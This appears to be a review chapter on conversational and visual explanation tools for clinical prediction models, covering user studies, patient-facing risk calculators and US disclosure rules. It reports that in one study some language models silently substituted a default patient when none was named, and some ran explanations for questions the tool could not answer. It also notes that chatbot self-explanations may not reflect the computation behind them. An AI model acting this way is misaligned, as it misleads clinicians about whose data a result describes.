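Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) described TalkToModel, an early system for questioning a model in ordinary language, in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. The system has a small command language, with operations for selecting patients, changing their values and running the prediction model. In one example, a user asks about patients over 30 and what would happen if their body-mass index rose by 10. The system selects those patients, runs a diabetes model, adds 10 to each patient's index and runs the model again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user then asks about "these people", another operation retrieves the last selection.

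A language model called T5 translates each question into a command. To train it, the developers wrote template questions with matching commands, and software filled in the names of a dataset's inputs to produce 20,000 to 40,000 examples. As T5 writes a command, the software blocks anything that would break the rules of the command language, so the command always runs, but it can still be the wrong one. On 190 test questions about the diabetes data, the best version wrote exactly the right command 76.8% of the time. For questions that combined operations in ways the training examples had not, the figure was 51.2%.

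Newer systems use a general-purpose language model without the special training. With each question, the software sends the model a list of the available functions, with what each one does and which values it needs. The model replies with one or more function calls. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to explain forecasts of a building's energy use. The best of the four language models tested returned the right calls for 93% to 94% of test questions. TalkToModel was tested on different questions, so the two systems' scores aren't directly comparable. Two of the other models scored between 74% and 79%, so function calling doesn't guarantee better translation.

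Both methods produce a command that someone can inspect. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave language models what-if questions about business data and had them write the code for an interactive display directly, without such a command. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of the displays didn't work. Many of those that worked looked plausible but misstated the question's goal, in up to 77.5% of the cases where this could be judged. When the models first wrote a structured specification of the question, 52% of the specifications were correct, and targeted repairs raised this to 80%. The repairs were possible because each error belonged to a named part of the specification, such as the goal or a constraint.

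### Keeping the results from the language model

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) adapts the Explainability Assistant to heart disease. For each question, the language model returns the function calls and a short description of what it is about to do. The tool then runs the functions on its own server and displays the results in fixed templates. The results never go back to the language model, whereas the energy version had an option to send it a summary.

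The language model can't misreport a result because it finishes writing before the calculation begins. If the woman's risk falls to 48%, the model can't change that to 84% or add a reassuring interpretation. The design also keeps patient records and computed explanations away from the outside company that runs the language model. But that company receives whatever the doctor types, so a question containing a patient's name or history would still disclose that information.

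The disadvantage is that the language model can't detect a strange result or combine several results into one answer. One participant in the study described below observed that the chat tended to return ranked tables when asked for the single most important factor. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary programs still compute the explanation, but the language model writes the reply, using their output and stored facts about what each kind of explanation is for. The reply can include a warning when a question goes beyond what the explanation covers, but it could also get a number wrong.

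The language model can still request the wrong calculation when the results are withheld. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 messages, many of them deliberately awkward. The best model, a version of Gemma 4, chose the right functions and values for 90% of the messages, and the worst for 72%. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in their user study because it was more stable to run. It scored 87% overall and 94% on simple, direct requests, but was right on only 2 of the 15 messages that conflicted with the earlier conversation.

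When a message didn't specify a patient, two of the models sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it. A doctor who asked "what is his risk?" would get a prediction for a different patient. The Explainability Assistant lists the functions it has run, but a busy doctor may not read a line of code. Showing the patient's name and age beside every result would make this mistake easier to catch. Some models also responded to questions about treatment or referral by running a series of explanations for the patient, when they should have replied that the tool couldn't answer.

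### The same explanations in chat and on a dashboard

To test whether chat itself helps, Barbu and colleagues gave participants the same explanations through the Explainability Assistant and through Explainer Dashboard, an open-source program with tabs, charts and sliders. Both tools offered SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries, and both used the same decision tree. The researchers had fitted the tree to 237 patients from a Cleveland clinic, and it was right for 80% of the patients held back for testing.

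The researchers recruited ten people and excluded five whose questionnaires suggested that they had used AI or taken part only for the €25 gift card. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and master's students in public health and physiotherapy. They worked online, unsupervised, and had six questions to answer with each interface. The two sets of questions were similar but concerned different patients, and the order of the interfaces varied. One question in each set asked for the participant's opinion. The answers to the other five were as follows.

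| Question | Chat | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict for this patient? | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| What happens if one input changes? | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Which input contributed most to this patient's prediction? | 4 of 5 correct | All 5 named the most important input overall |
| What is the model (chat) or the dataset (dashboard)? | 4 of 5 correct | 2 of 5 gave a proper description |
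| What else would change the prediction? | 5 of 5 gave a proper answer | 4 of 5 gave a proper answer, 1 gave up |

The third row shows the clearest difference. The dashboard showed the ranking for one patient next to the ranking for all patients, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which to use. The chat returned the ranking for the patient they had asked about. Slack and colleagues had found something similar in a larger study. In that study, 45 healthcare workers answered questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and the same dashboard program. They answered 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting questions they gave up on as wrong. Two questions about the most important inputs for individual predictions accounted for nearly half of their mistakes with the dashboard.

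The advantage of chat may therefore come partly from a weakness of this dashboard. A dashboard that showed only the current patient's ranking might remove much of the difference. The tasks in both studies also mostly involved finding information, and a doctor who finds the right number quickly may still draw the wrong conclusion about the patient.

When asked what model made the predictions, one participant wrongly answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model that ran the chat. Someone who believes this will judge the predictions by what they have heard about chatbots instead of asking about the small decision tree that made them and its data from 237 patients. They may also assume that the prediction draws on general medical knowledge, which it doesn't. Five participants are too few to show how common the mistake is, but it is easy to make because the chatbot is the only part of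 the system that users talk to. A line above each result, such as "Calculated by the heart-disease model, not by the chatbot", might prevent it.

Participants rated the chat higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, typically by two points on a five-point scale. Median ratings for trust and willingness to use the interface again were the same for both. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally on everything. All three people who gave follow-up interviews wanted a combination of the two. One said a dashboard looks more professional in a clinic because it shows that the person using it has expertise.

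Some problems came from the model's inputs rather than the choice between chat and dashboard. A participant in Estonian primary care pointed out that family doctors there don't have one of the inputs, the number of major heart vessels visible on an X-ray examination. Estonian clinics also record cholesterol in mmol/L, while the tool used mg/dL. A chat interface could convert the units, but it couldn't provide the vessel count without the examination.

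### Mixing calculated and generated answers

In *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that combines charts with chat. The tool first compares each question with the kinds that TalkToModel can handle. If there is a close match, a T5 parser translates the question and the software runs the calculation. Any other question goes to Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model, along with the patient's values, the chart on the screen and the last three exchanges.

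This lets users ask about almost anything, but it mixes two kinds of answer in one conversation. "Glucose contributed most to her risk" may come from a calculation on the diabetes model, while an explanation of why glucose matters may be text generated by Claude Haiku. A tool like this should label each answer with its source.

The tool also shows published evidence about each risk factor. A language model found the references, and the researchers checked them by hand and stored them, so users don't receive newly generated citations. For each important factor, a chart compares the range recommended in medical sources with an "AI-observed range", which is the middle half of the values among patients with the same prediction. This range shows users a little of the data, but not who the patients were or how they were diagnosed.

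The researchers recruited 30 health professionals online, 23 of them nurses, and had them work through four tasks. Participants used the chat about 17 times each and the charts about five times. Of their questions, 30% were about explanations of the model, the most common topic, and 23% were requests for recommendations. Twenty-nine participants said the chat helped them understand the explanations, and 28 said the scientific evidence increased their trust. Eight distrusted the output because they didn't know enough about the data behind it, and 26 found the recommendations too generic.

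These opinions are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group without the chat, and the tasks told people to use it. The researchers also excluded anyone who asked far fewer questions than expected or asked unrelated ones, which probably removed some of the people who liked the chat least. They didn't test whether participants' understanding was correct. One participant wrongly thought that a reference showed that the AI's decision was "not generated by the AI system in error". A paper can confirm that high glucose raises the risk of diabetes even when the model, which was right for 73% of test patients, is wrong about a particular patient. Another participant wanted to read the cited papers before trusting them.

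### When the language model gives the advice itself

So far, the language model has only been a way to query a separate prediction model. But many clinicians and patients now ask a chatbot directly for a medical opinion. Suppose the physician describes the man with the chest infection to a chatbot, and it replies that he may have sepsis. She then asks whose records it learned from.

The chatbot generates the second reply as it did the first, one likely word after another, without consulting a list of its training documents. The reply may still be correct, for instance if the developer has put a description of the data into the chatbot's standing instructions. But she can confirm it only from the developer's documentation, and the developer may not have disclosed the data. In that case, further questions may produce a confident, detailed answer, but they won't produce the missing facts.

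She has a similar problem if she asks the chatbot why it suggested sepsis. In the fictional sepsis model, lactate adds 1.8 to the man's score, and anyone can check the multiplication. But if the chatbot replies that the lactate was decisive, that reply is also generated text, not a measurement of what influenced the first one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) cites warnings in earlier research that a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

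One experiment tested something close to a counterfactual explanation. It gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. After answering each question, a model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different answer correct, and then answer the changed question. For a question about the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, one model doubled the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, and the correct dose doubled as well. For a question about a young man with an inflamed bowel, another model changed only the patient's sex, and its answer stayed the same. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 63% of its attempts to change the answer.

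The test was harsh in one respect, because the researchers used the first different option on the list as the new answer, and sometimes no small change to the patient could make that option correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made nearly all the judgements about whether a change was plausible, including most of those about its own changes, and no clinician checked them. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a chatbot's claim that "a lactate of 1.5 would have changed my answer". DiCE checks its suggestions by running the prediction model. A user can do the same with a chatbot by editing the case and asking again in a new conversation, preferably several times because the answer may vary.

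### Checking a claim against its source

The physician can also check whether a claim agrees with a source. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, distinguish between tools that add citations to an answer after generating it and tools that first retrieve approved guidelines and studies, then restrict the language model to those. They propose a system of the second kind that logs the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, so a reviewer could see which version of a guideline the model had received. They haven't built it. Giving a language model the right document also doesn't guarantee that it will report the contents correctly, so someone still has to compare the answer with the source.

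When the chatbot summarises a patient's record, the clinician can check the summary against that record. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tests a display that makes this check quick. When a clinician clicks any sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it, scrolled to the matching sentence, which is highlighted.

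To match a summary sentence with a sentence in its source note, the software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates how similar the lists are and picks the most similar sentence in the note. If the similarity is at least 0.70, the software classifies the summary sentence as verified.

"Verified" is too strong a word for a match based on similarity, because "He has a history of heart failure" and "He has no history of heart failure" share a subject and most of their words, and could easily pass the test. The researchers chose the 0.70 threshold after looking at examples and did not formally validate it. The software also highlights only one sentence, even when the summary combines several from the same note. Clinicians can't click on information the summary left out, such as an allergy.

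Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 clinicians and medical students tried the display on two invented patient records. They gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Twenty-two rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9 or 10 out of 10, and six rated it at 6 or lower. They liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or surprising. The study didn't measure how quickly or accurately they checked statements, or whether they noticed errors in the summaries. One of the three researchers works for the company Abstractive Health. The links make checking easier, but readers may feel less need to use them when they see that every sentence has a source.

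These links are also a kind of provenance, but they give no information about training data. Clicking one can show that the man's heart failure appears in a note from 2021, but not whose records the language model learned from or whether it summarises records like his less accurately than others. An interface that uses the word "source" for both patient notes and training data could lead users to think the links cover both.

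### Whether advice changes when the case hardly does

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's advice depends on details that shouldn't matter. They took written medical cases and changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the text in a more emotional or hesitant tone. They then asked five language models whether each patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed to see a clinician in person, and whether the patient needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions about some of the cases, and none saw more than one version of a case.

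On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians did (90.5%). When the tone became more emotional, its score fell by 10 percentage points, and the score of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell by 16. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the cases made this worse.

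A change of tone might reasonably affect a decision, since a frightened patient may be sicker. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice for both versions. The models' scores still fell, by between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Selecting cases where the physicians had been consistent biases the comparison in their favor, but the results still show that the models often changed their advice when a panel of physicians would not have.

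MedGemma's answers changed least when the cases were altered, but it was also the least accurate on the original cases. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so a hospital committee would need to test both consistency and accuracy. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently. A language model wrote the altered cases, which may not read like messages from real patients.

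Other tests in 2026 found similar effects. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to the start of each exam question, and 20% of the answers changed. Some of those changes may have been justified, because the added sentence described a 45-year-old whenever a case didn't open with the patient's age, even if the patient was a newborn. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports a simpler test in which researchers inserted repeated, irrelevant or reworded information into diagnostic cases. Between 8% and 32% of the answers changed, depending on the language model and the insertion. When the researchers added software that controlled how the models handled evidence, the range fell to 1% to 4%.

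## Interfaces made for patients

Patients mostly use prediction tools for decisions they have time to consider, such as whether to have chemotherapy after surgery or how to avoid diabetes. A patient may not know what the abbreviations stand for, and she has not seen earlier patients whose results she could compare with her own. She also has to live with the outcome, so a percentage that her doctor treats as one more finding may frighten her. Some inputs, such as weight and smoking, describe her own behaviour, so she may naturally read the prediction as advice.

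### Choosing treatment with Predict

Predict is a public website that estimates how different treatments after surgery for early invasive breast cancer affect survival. It is meant for clinicians, patients and their families, and includes advice that patients use it with a medical professional. The first version served mainly clinicians. Farmer, Pearson and colleagues rebuilt it after consulting patients, members of the public and cancer specialists (*Redevelopment of the Predict*, 2021).

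The user enters the woman's age, the size and grade of the tumour, the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer, and some test results, such as whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors. She or her doctor then selects treatments, and the display updates at once to show how many similar women are expected to survive for up to 15 years with each combination.

Selecting a treatment here differs from moving the heart-rate slider in the sepsis model because the developers took the treatment effects from the combined results of randomised trials. Chance decides who gets which treatment in these trials, so the effects aren't estimated from women who happened to get each one. Hormone therapy multiplies the rate of death from breast cancer by 0.68, and chemotherapy by 0.78.

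Suppose that, after surgery alone, 80 of 100 women would not die of breast cancer within ten years. Hormone therapy raises this to 0.80^0.68, or 86%, and adding chemotherapy raises it to 0.80^(0.68 × 0.78), or 89%. If 90% would survive all other causes of death over the same period, multiplying the breast cancer figure for each treatment by 0.90 gives the percentage still alive at ten years.

| Treatment after surgery | Alive after ten years, out of 100 |
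|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Hormone therapy | 77 |
| Hormone therapy and chemotherapy | 80 |
| The same, counting deaths that chemotherapy causes | 78 |

The last row matters because chemotherapy raises the rate of death from other causes by about 20%. The older version of the site ignored this, so it would have shown a gain of 3 women from chemotherapy instead of 1. Clinicians told Farmer and colleagues that the site was most useful when the predicted gain was small, around 3 to 5 percentage points. With gains that small, the omission could change the advice.

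The older version also relied on data from women diagnosed in eastern England between 1999 and 2003. Patients on internet forums correctly complained that the figures were out of date and that someone diagnosed today would probably do better. The developers refitted the model to data from about 35,000 women diagnosed between 2000 and 2017 and compared the two versions on records from another English region. The old version rated 10,053 women in that region at moderate or high risk, which would make them candidates for chemotherapy. The new version rated 3,821 of them (38%) as low risk. The older site now carries a notice that a version launched in spring 2024 uses more recent data and takes harms from treatment into account.

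Predict describes its source as "data from similar women in the past", where "similar" means similar on the inputs the site asks for. The data contain nothing on other illnesses, so a woman with severe heart disease gets the same prediction as a healthy woman of her age with the same tumour. Users can also see a result before learning that the tool doesn't cover them. In the forum post *Predict Breast Tool Online*, briarrose (2025) describes entering her details and seeing her chances of survival, then reading that the tool doesn't apply to cancer in both breasts, which she had had. An opening question to check whether the tool covers the user would prevent this.

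### How the numbers are drawn

Predict can show its results as a table, a survival curve, a stacked bar chart, a sentence or an icon array. An icon array is a grid of 100 small shapes, each representing one woman and coloured by outcome. Researchers on risk communication often recommend icon arrays. The seven women in a focus group run by Farmer and colleagues generally liked them but found human-shaped icons too upsetting, so the site uses abstract shapes.

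The bar chart caused a different problem. Before the redesign, 50 members of the public entered a made-up patient's details and reported her predicted survival. The right figure was given by 92% for no treatment after surgery, 58% for hormone therapy, and 46% for hormone therapy plus chemotherapy. People who got it wrong had reported the increase instead of the total. In the invented example above, they would have answered 5 instead of 77. Some may have misunderstood the question rather than the chart, but many also said they would prefer to see totals.

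The new site adds the survival rate that would apply if nobody died of breast cancer, which is 90% in the example. This shows a patient that no treatment could raise the 72% survival rate by more than 18 percentage points. Some forum users preferred another calculator, CancerMath, because its predictions were more hopeful, but it leaves out deaths from causes other than breast cancer. With the example's invented figures, it would show 80% instead of 72% for the same woman, even though her prospects are the same.

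Farmer and colleagues received mixed opinions on uncertainty ranges, so they included them but turned them off by default. They also point out that the ranges matter most when the benefit is small. A woman deciding whether to have chemotherapy for a gain of one percentage point therefore needs the range most, but she has to know that she can turn it on.

### An interactive diabetes-risk display

Most of Predict's inputs describe a tumour, and the patient can't change them. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) tests a display that lets people change inputs closer to daily life. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to predict type 2 diabetes from medical and family history, laboratory results and genetic variants. The user loads a file containing all this information and can then change only age, weight and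 smoking status.

The screen shows the predicted risk beside a population average. One chart shows how common each risk level is, and another shows how each input moved the prediction away from the average. The screen also lists the model's accuracy and limitations. The researchers simulated the population figures from published summary statistics.

The 15 participants were classmates, lab-mates and relatives of the researchers, with an average age of 28 and mostly scientific or technical backgrounds. They all saw sample data and tried to imagine it was their own. They spent five to eight minutes on the results and another five to eight changing the inputs. Nobody used a version with fixed inputs, so the study can't show what being able to change them added.

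The researchers compared how well participants thought they understood the display with how well they actually did. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 5 on eight points, such as what the risk percentage meant, and then answered questions that the researchers scored. Of the nine people with both kinds of score, six understood the results better than they had thought, and eight understood the adjustable inputs better than they had thought.

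This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A modest person may rate herself a 3 and still answer well, and the researchers decided how strictly to mark the answers. With only nine participants, they sensibly ran no significance tests. Answers about the adjustable inputs were counted as correct if they matched what the display did. At some settings the predicted risk rose when the weight was lowered, so a participant who reported this had understood the display correctly but learned something misleading about diabetes.

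Participants noticed that the display did not behave as they expected. One would have trusted it more if it had, and another lost confidence because smoking made no difference. The clinicians who trusted a warning score when it matched their own impression also judged a model by their expectations, but the participants' expectations about weight and smoking were probably more accurate than the model.

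The effects on risk perception are hard to determine because several participants weren't sure what risk they were looking at. Some couldn't tell whether the percentage meant having diabetes now or getting it later. One asked whether it covered ten years or a lifetime, and another didn't know that "T2D" stood for type 2 diabetes. They also wanted a comparison with people like themselves instead of with the whole population.

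Ngai and colleagues asked about plans to change behaviour only in interviews, and they don't report how many participants formed one. One participant complained that the display gave no "proactive advice". Another had learned only that diabetes was worth looking into, not what to do differently. A third planned to look up whether the effect of weight was real. Few felt moved to act, which isn't surprising since the data weren't their own. The researchers did not track participants' behaviour afterwards.

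### Does the slider promise too much?

*Understanding breast cancer risk assessment tools*, an interview from the US National Cancer Institute, suggests that people "play around with" inputs such as alcohol and body-mass index, and that the answers could help them decide on lifestyle changes. But suppose a tool shows a diabetes risk of 30% at 95 kg and 22% at 80 kg. The tool has only compared heavier people with lighter ones, yet a user will probably conclude that losing 15 kg would cut her risk by 8 percentage points.

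The diabetes display sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong, so it can't be defended on the grounds that patients who overestimate the benefit of losing weight or quitting smoking still do something healthy. Even when the direction is right, exaggeration can backfire if a patient loses weight, sees little change at her next check-up and gives up.

Better modelling is another possible answer. Ngai and colleagues recommend linking the inputs, because losing weight may also change cholesterol, which their display held fixed. They also suggest letting people adjust diet or exercise instead of weight. Diet and exercise are closer to what people decide, but modelling them requires more knowledge of causes. The software would have to estimate how much weight a particular person would lose by walking every day, and how much that would lower her risk.

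Predict solves this more convincingly by taking the effect from randomised trials. Where no suitable trial exists, the interface can still offer the comparison if it is worded honestly, as in "People like you who weigh 80 kg have a risk of 22%".

### Intentions and measured behaviour

In *Interactive Digital Visualization Counseling for Lifestyle Change in Patients at Risk*, Svenšek, Lorber and colleagues (2026) followed people for six months after they saw an interactive risk display. The researchers enrolled 119 adults aged 40 or over in Slovenian primary care who had at least one risk factor for heart disease but no diagnosis. The display, Petal-X, shows a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, calculated from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The researchers then changed the values to recommended targets to show how far the risk could fall.

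Participants received usual care, a glucose sensor to wear for ten days, Petal-X, or both Petal-X and the sensor. At the start and after six months, they filled in a questionnaire about their habits and the researchers measured their risk. The group averages changed as follows.

| Group | Rise in self-reported lifestyle score | Fall in ten-year risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Petal-X and glucose sensor | 5.3 | 0.81 |
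| Glucose sensor only | 4.3 | 0.55 |
| Petal-X only | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Usual care | 5.1 | 0.17 |

Neither outcome differed significantly between the groups (P = 0.42 for lifestyle and 0.35 for risk). People who had usual care reported about as much improvement as those who had both tools, but their measured risk fell least. The reports may be similar partly because everyone received a personal summary of their test results, which the researchers describe as motivating in itself.

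The trial can't rule out a useful effect. It was a feasibility study with no sample size calculation, and only 101 participants returned at six months. The groups also differed in education, and the researcher who enrolled people knew which group the next person would join. The lower risk in the groups that saw Petal-X isn't yet an established effect, but it may be worth testing in a larger trial.

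*Risk Visualization With Petal-X and Continuous Glucose Monitoring to Support Person-Centered Care* (2026) reports interviews with six patients from the trial, all of whom had used both tools, and six nurses at the same health centre. Its main theme is that the tools support motivation and lifestyle change. Someone who read only the interviews would probably think the display had worked.

Other evidence suggests that a number alone may have little effect. *Effect of pictorial-based information about atherosclerosis on adherence to lifestyle recommendations* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that risk information in words or figures seldom leads to lasting change. The trial it reports instead sent people pictures based on ultrasound scans of their own arteries. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues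 (2026) describe mixed results on whether risk calculators make patients more likely to follow treatment recommendations, and say that the effect of AI tools is still unclear.

None of these studies recorded what patients decided after questioning a model. Farmer and colleagues, for example, tested whether people could use and understand Predict. To test whether questioning a model affects decisions, researchers could give half of the patients a fixed prediction and the other half the same prediction with what-if controls, then record which treatment they chose or whether they still smoked a year later.

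### What patients want to know about an AI tool

Patients often don't know that clinical AI tools exist, so they can't ask about them even if they have a legal right to an explanation. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) reports a survey of 313 patients in a US safety-net health system, which serves many people with low incomes or no insurance. Of these patients, 84% knew of commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of AI being used to diagnose disease, and only 40% had heard of it being used to predict illness or death. Only 5% of the people invited took part, so the true figures could be quite different.

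Patients ask about data when researchers raise the subject. In the interviews reported in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* (2026), a 68-year-old man wanted to know the sources and whether the statistics were up to date. Others wondered about drug companies' influence, or whether the aim was to save money. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), a focus-group participant wanted to know who had made a smartwatch and its software, because knowing how reliable the company was would help them judge the software's accuracy.

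*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such facts change people's choices. In the study, 340 US adults saw 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For each pair, they chose which device they would trust more, then which they would be more likely to use in their own care. The labels varied in eight ways. The figures below show how many percentage points each difference added to the chance that people would choose a device.

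| Difference between labels | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval stated, or not | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High performance, or low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Clinician's oversight stated, or not | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care stated, or not | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing, or must opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Expert endorsement stated, or not | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation, or internal only | 2.8 | 3.6 |
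| Proactive safety checks, or reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

People preferred the more accurate device, so performance figures moved trust in the right direction. The effect was 22.0 points among people with high health literacy and 11.1 among those with low health literacy, so the figures seem to be less useful to the group that needs more help.

None of the eight items was specifically about the training data. Validation comes closest, because external validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where its training data came from. It added only 2.8 points to trust and 3.6 to use, although this kind of test exposed the flaws in the first Epic sepsis model. Patients may not care about validation, or they may not know what the term implies. In 84% of their ratings, participants agreed that a label was easy to understand, but the researchers didn't check whether they had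 understood it.

In a second experiment, the same people rated four labels one at a time. In 71% of the ratings they said they would trust the device's results, and in 63% they said they would seek a second opinion. For many patients, trusting a result evidently doesn't mean acting on it without a second opinion.

All these choices were hypothetical. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a similar experiment about diagnosing a rash, warns that preferences in online surveys might not match real behaviour. It also notes that such experiments assume patients know AI is involved in their care.

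### When more detail burdens or alarms

A fuller display may leave some patients worse off. Farmer and colleagues found that many people would avoid a prognosis tool for fear of bad news. One forum user asked why anyone would want to know a predicted survival rate when living through the illness was bad enough. Complexity also discourages people. A participant in the diabetes study thought that people who didn't understand a display would not try to learn.

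Zhu and colleagues found little sign of overload. Participants disagreed that a label was too mentally demanding in 64% of their ratings and agreed in 27%. None of the eight items made a significant difference. But 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and reading a short label about a watch is much easier than facing one's own chance of dying.

Predict deals with the problem by starting with a simple display and letting users ask for more. This reduces the amount of detail patients face, but the main number can still shock them. A site could ask a patient whether she wants to see survival figures before it shows them, and let her read about the treatments first. Ngai and colleagues warn that people who see green may stop reading, and suggest a colour gradient with more steps than red and green.

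However, leaving the number out withholds information that patients may need to decide on treatment. Some forum users were surprised at how little their treatment had added to their chances, and people in the public focus group and survey said they might refuse a treatment with a small benefit if the side effects were severe. A woman can't make that choice if she doesn't know that chemotherapy would save about one in 100 women like her. She also needs to know how likely the side effects are, and the older version of Predict refers her to cancer charities for the details.

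## Disclosure rules and whether clinicians read what is disclosed

For about two years, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to provide something like a Model Facts label for each predictive tool they supply. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, partly because the government found no sign that anyone was reading the labels.

### What the US rules required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for health-record software. Companies can choose whether to take part, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to earn higher Medicare payments and avoid cuts, as the National Law Review explains. According to HHS (2023), 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals used certified products.

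In January 2024, ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule, which revised the requirements for decision support. Companies had until the end of that year to comply. For tools that apply rules written by experts, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes such as the published source, the developer, the funder, the revision date and whether the tool uses demographic data. The requirements for predictive tools are much longer, and Akin Gump's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* counts 31 source attributes in nine categories, up from 14 in ONC's draft.

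| Category | Number of attributes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funder, and what the output is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, and how relevant they are to the intended setting |
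| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developers tried to prevent and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, where, how and on which patients |
| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness in different test data, and any studies of outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks the tool, and its results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | When the developers update the tool and correct problems |

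The Dutch clinicians could have learned from the development category whether a model's training data left out pregnant women. But none of the 31 attributes directly covers how the developers decided which past patients had the outcome. A company could have listed "risk of sepsis" as the output without mentioning that the sepsis cases in its training data came from billing codes. The rule also let companies state that information on external validation was unavailable.

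Companies had to write the attributes in plain language. HIMSS quotes the rule as allowing access "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a link several menus deep could have been enough. Epic's breakdown of its sepsis score had been similarly hard to find. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software companies, but a clinician is unlikely to do that during a night shift.

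The rule covered any predictive tool that a company supplied as part of its certified product. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that this included tools another company had developed. The rule did not cover models that hospitals built for themselves. The certified product had to let a few designated users edit the attributes and add new ones, so a hospital could record how well a tool worked on its own patients.

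### Why ONC withdrew them

In December 2025, ONC (2025) proposed to remove the source attributes and a requirement that companies manage the risks of their predictive tools. The proposal, called HTI-5, followed an executive order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The new administration had already revoked the two earlier orders that ONC cited when it issued HTI-1.

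ONC also gave practical reasons. Software companies had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It found no published research showing that they had helped hospitals evaluate AI, and no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help organisations and professionals decide whether to use a tool.

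When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it later said that such benefits were not appearing. Companies in the certification programme complained that competitors outside it sold similar AI without having to disclose anything, and ONC acknowledged that it had no authority to treat them all alike.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. In a February 2026 letter from the California Department of Justice, the state's attorney general objected to each of ONC's reasons for changing them. The attorney general argues that ONC should improve the labels if hospitals find them hard to use, and also points out that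 federal anti-discrimination law requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input, which will be harder without the labels.

The attorney general's office had been asking California hospitals about such tools since August 2022. Many said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally couldn't see how the seller had built it. Some had removed race from their data but didn't report checking whether this had reduced bias. Removing race doesn't guarantee that a tool is unbiased, since the cost algorithm that favoured White patients didn't use race either.

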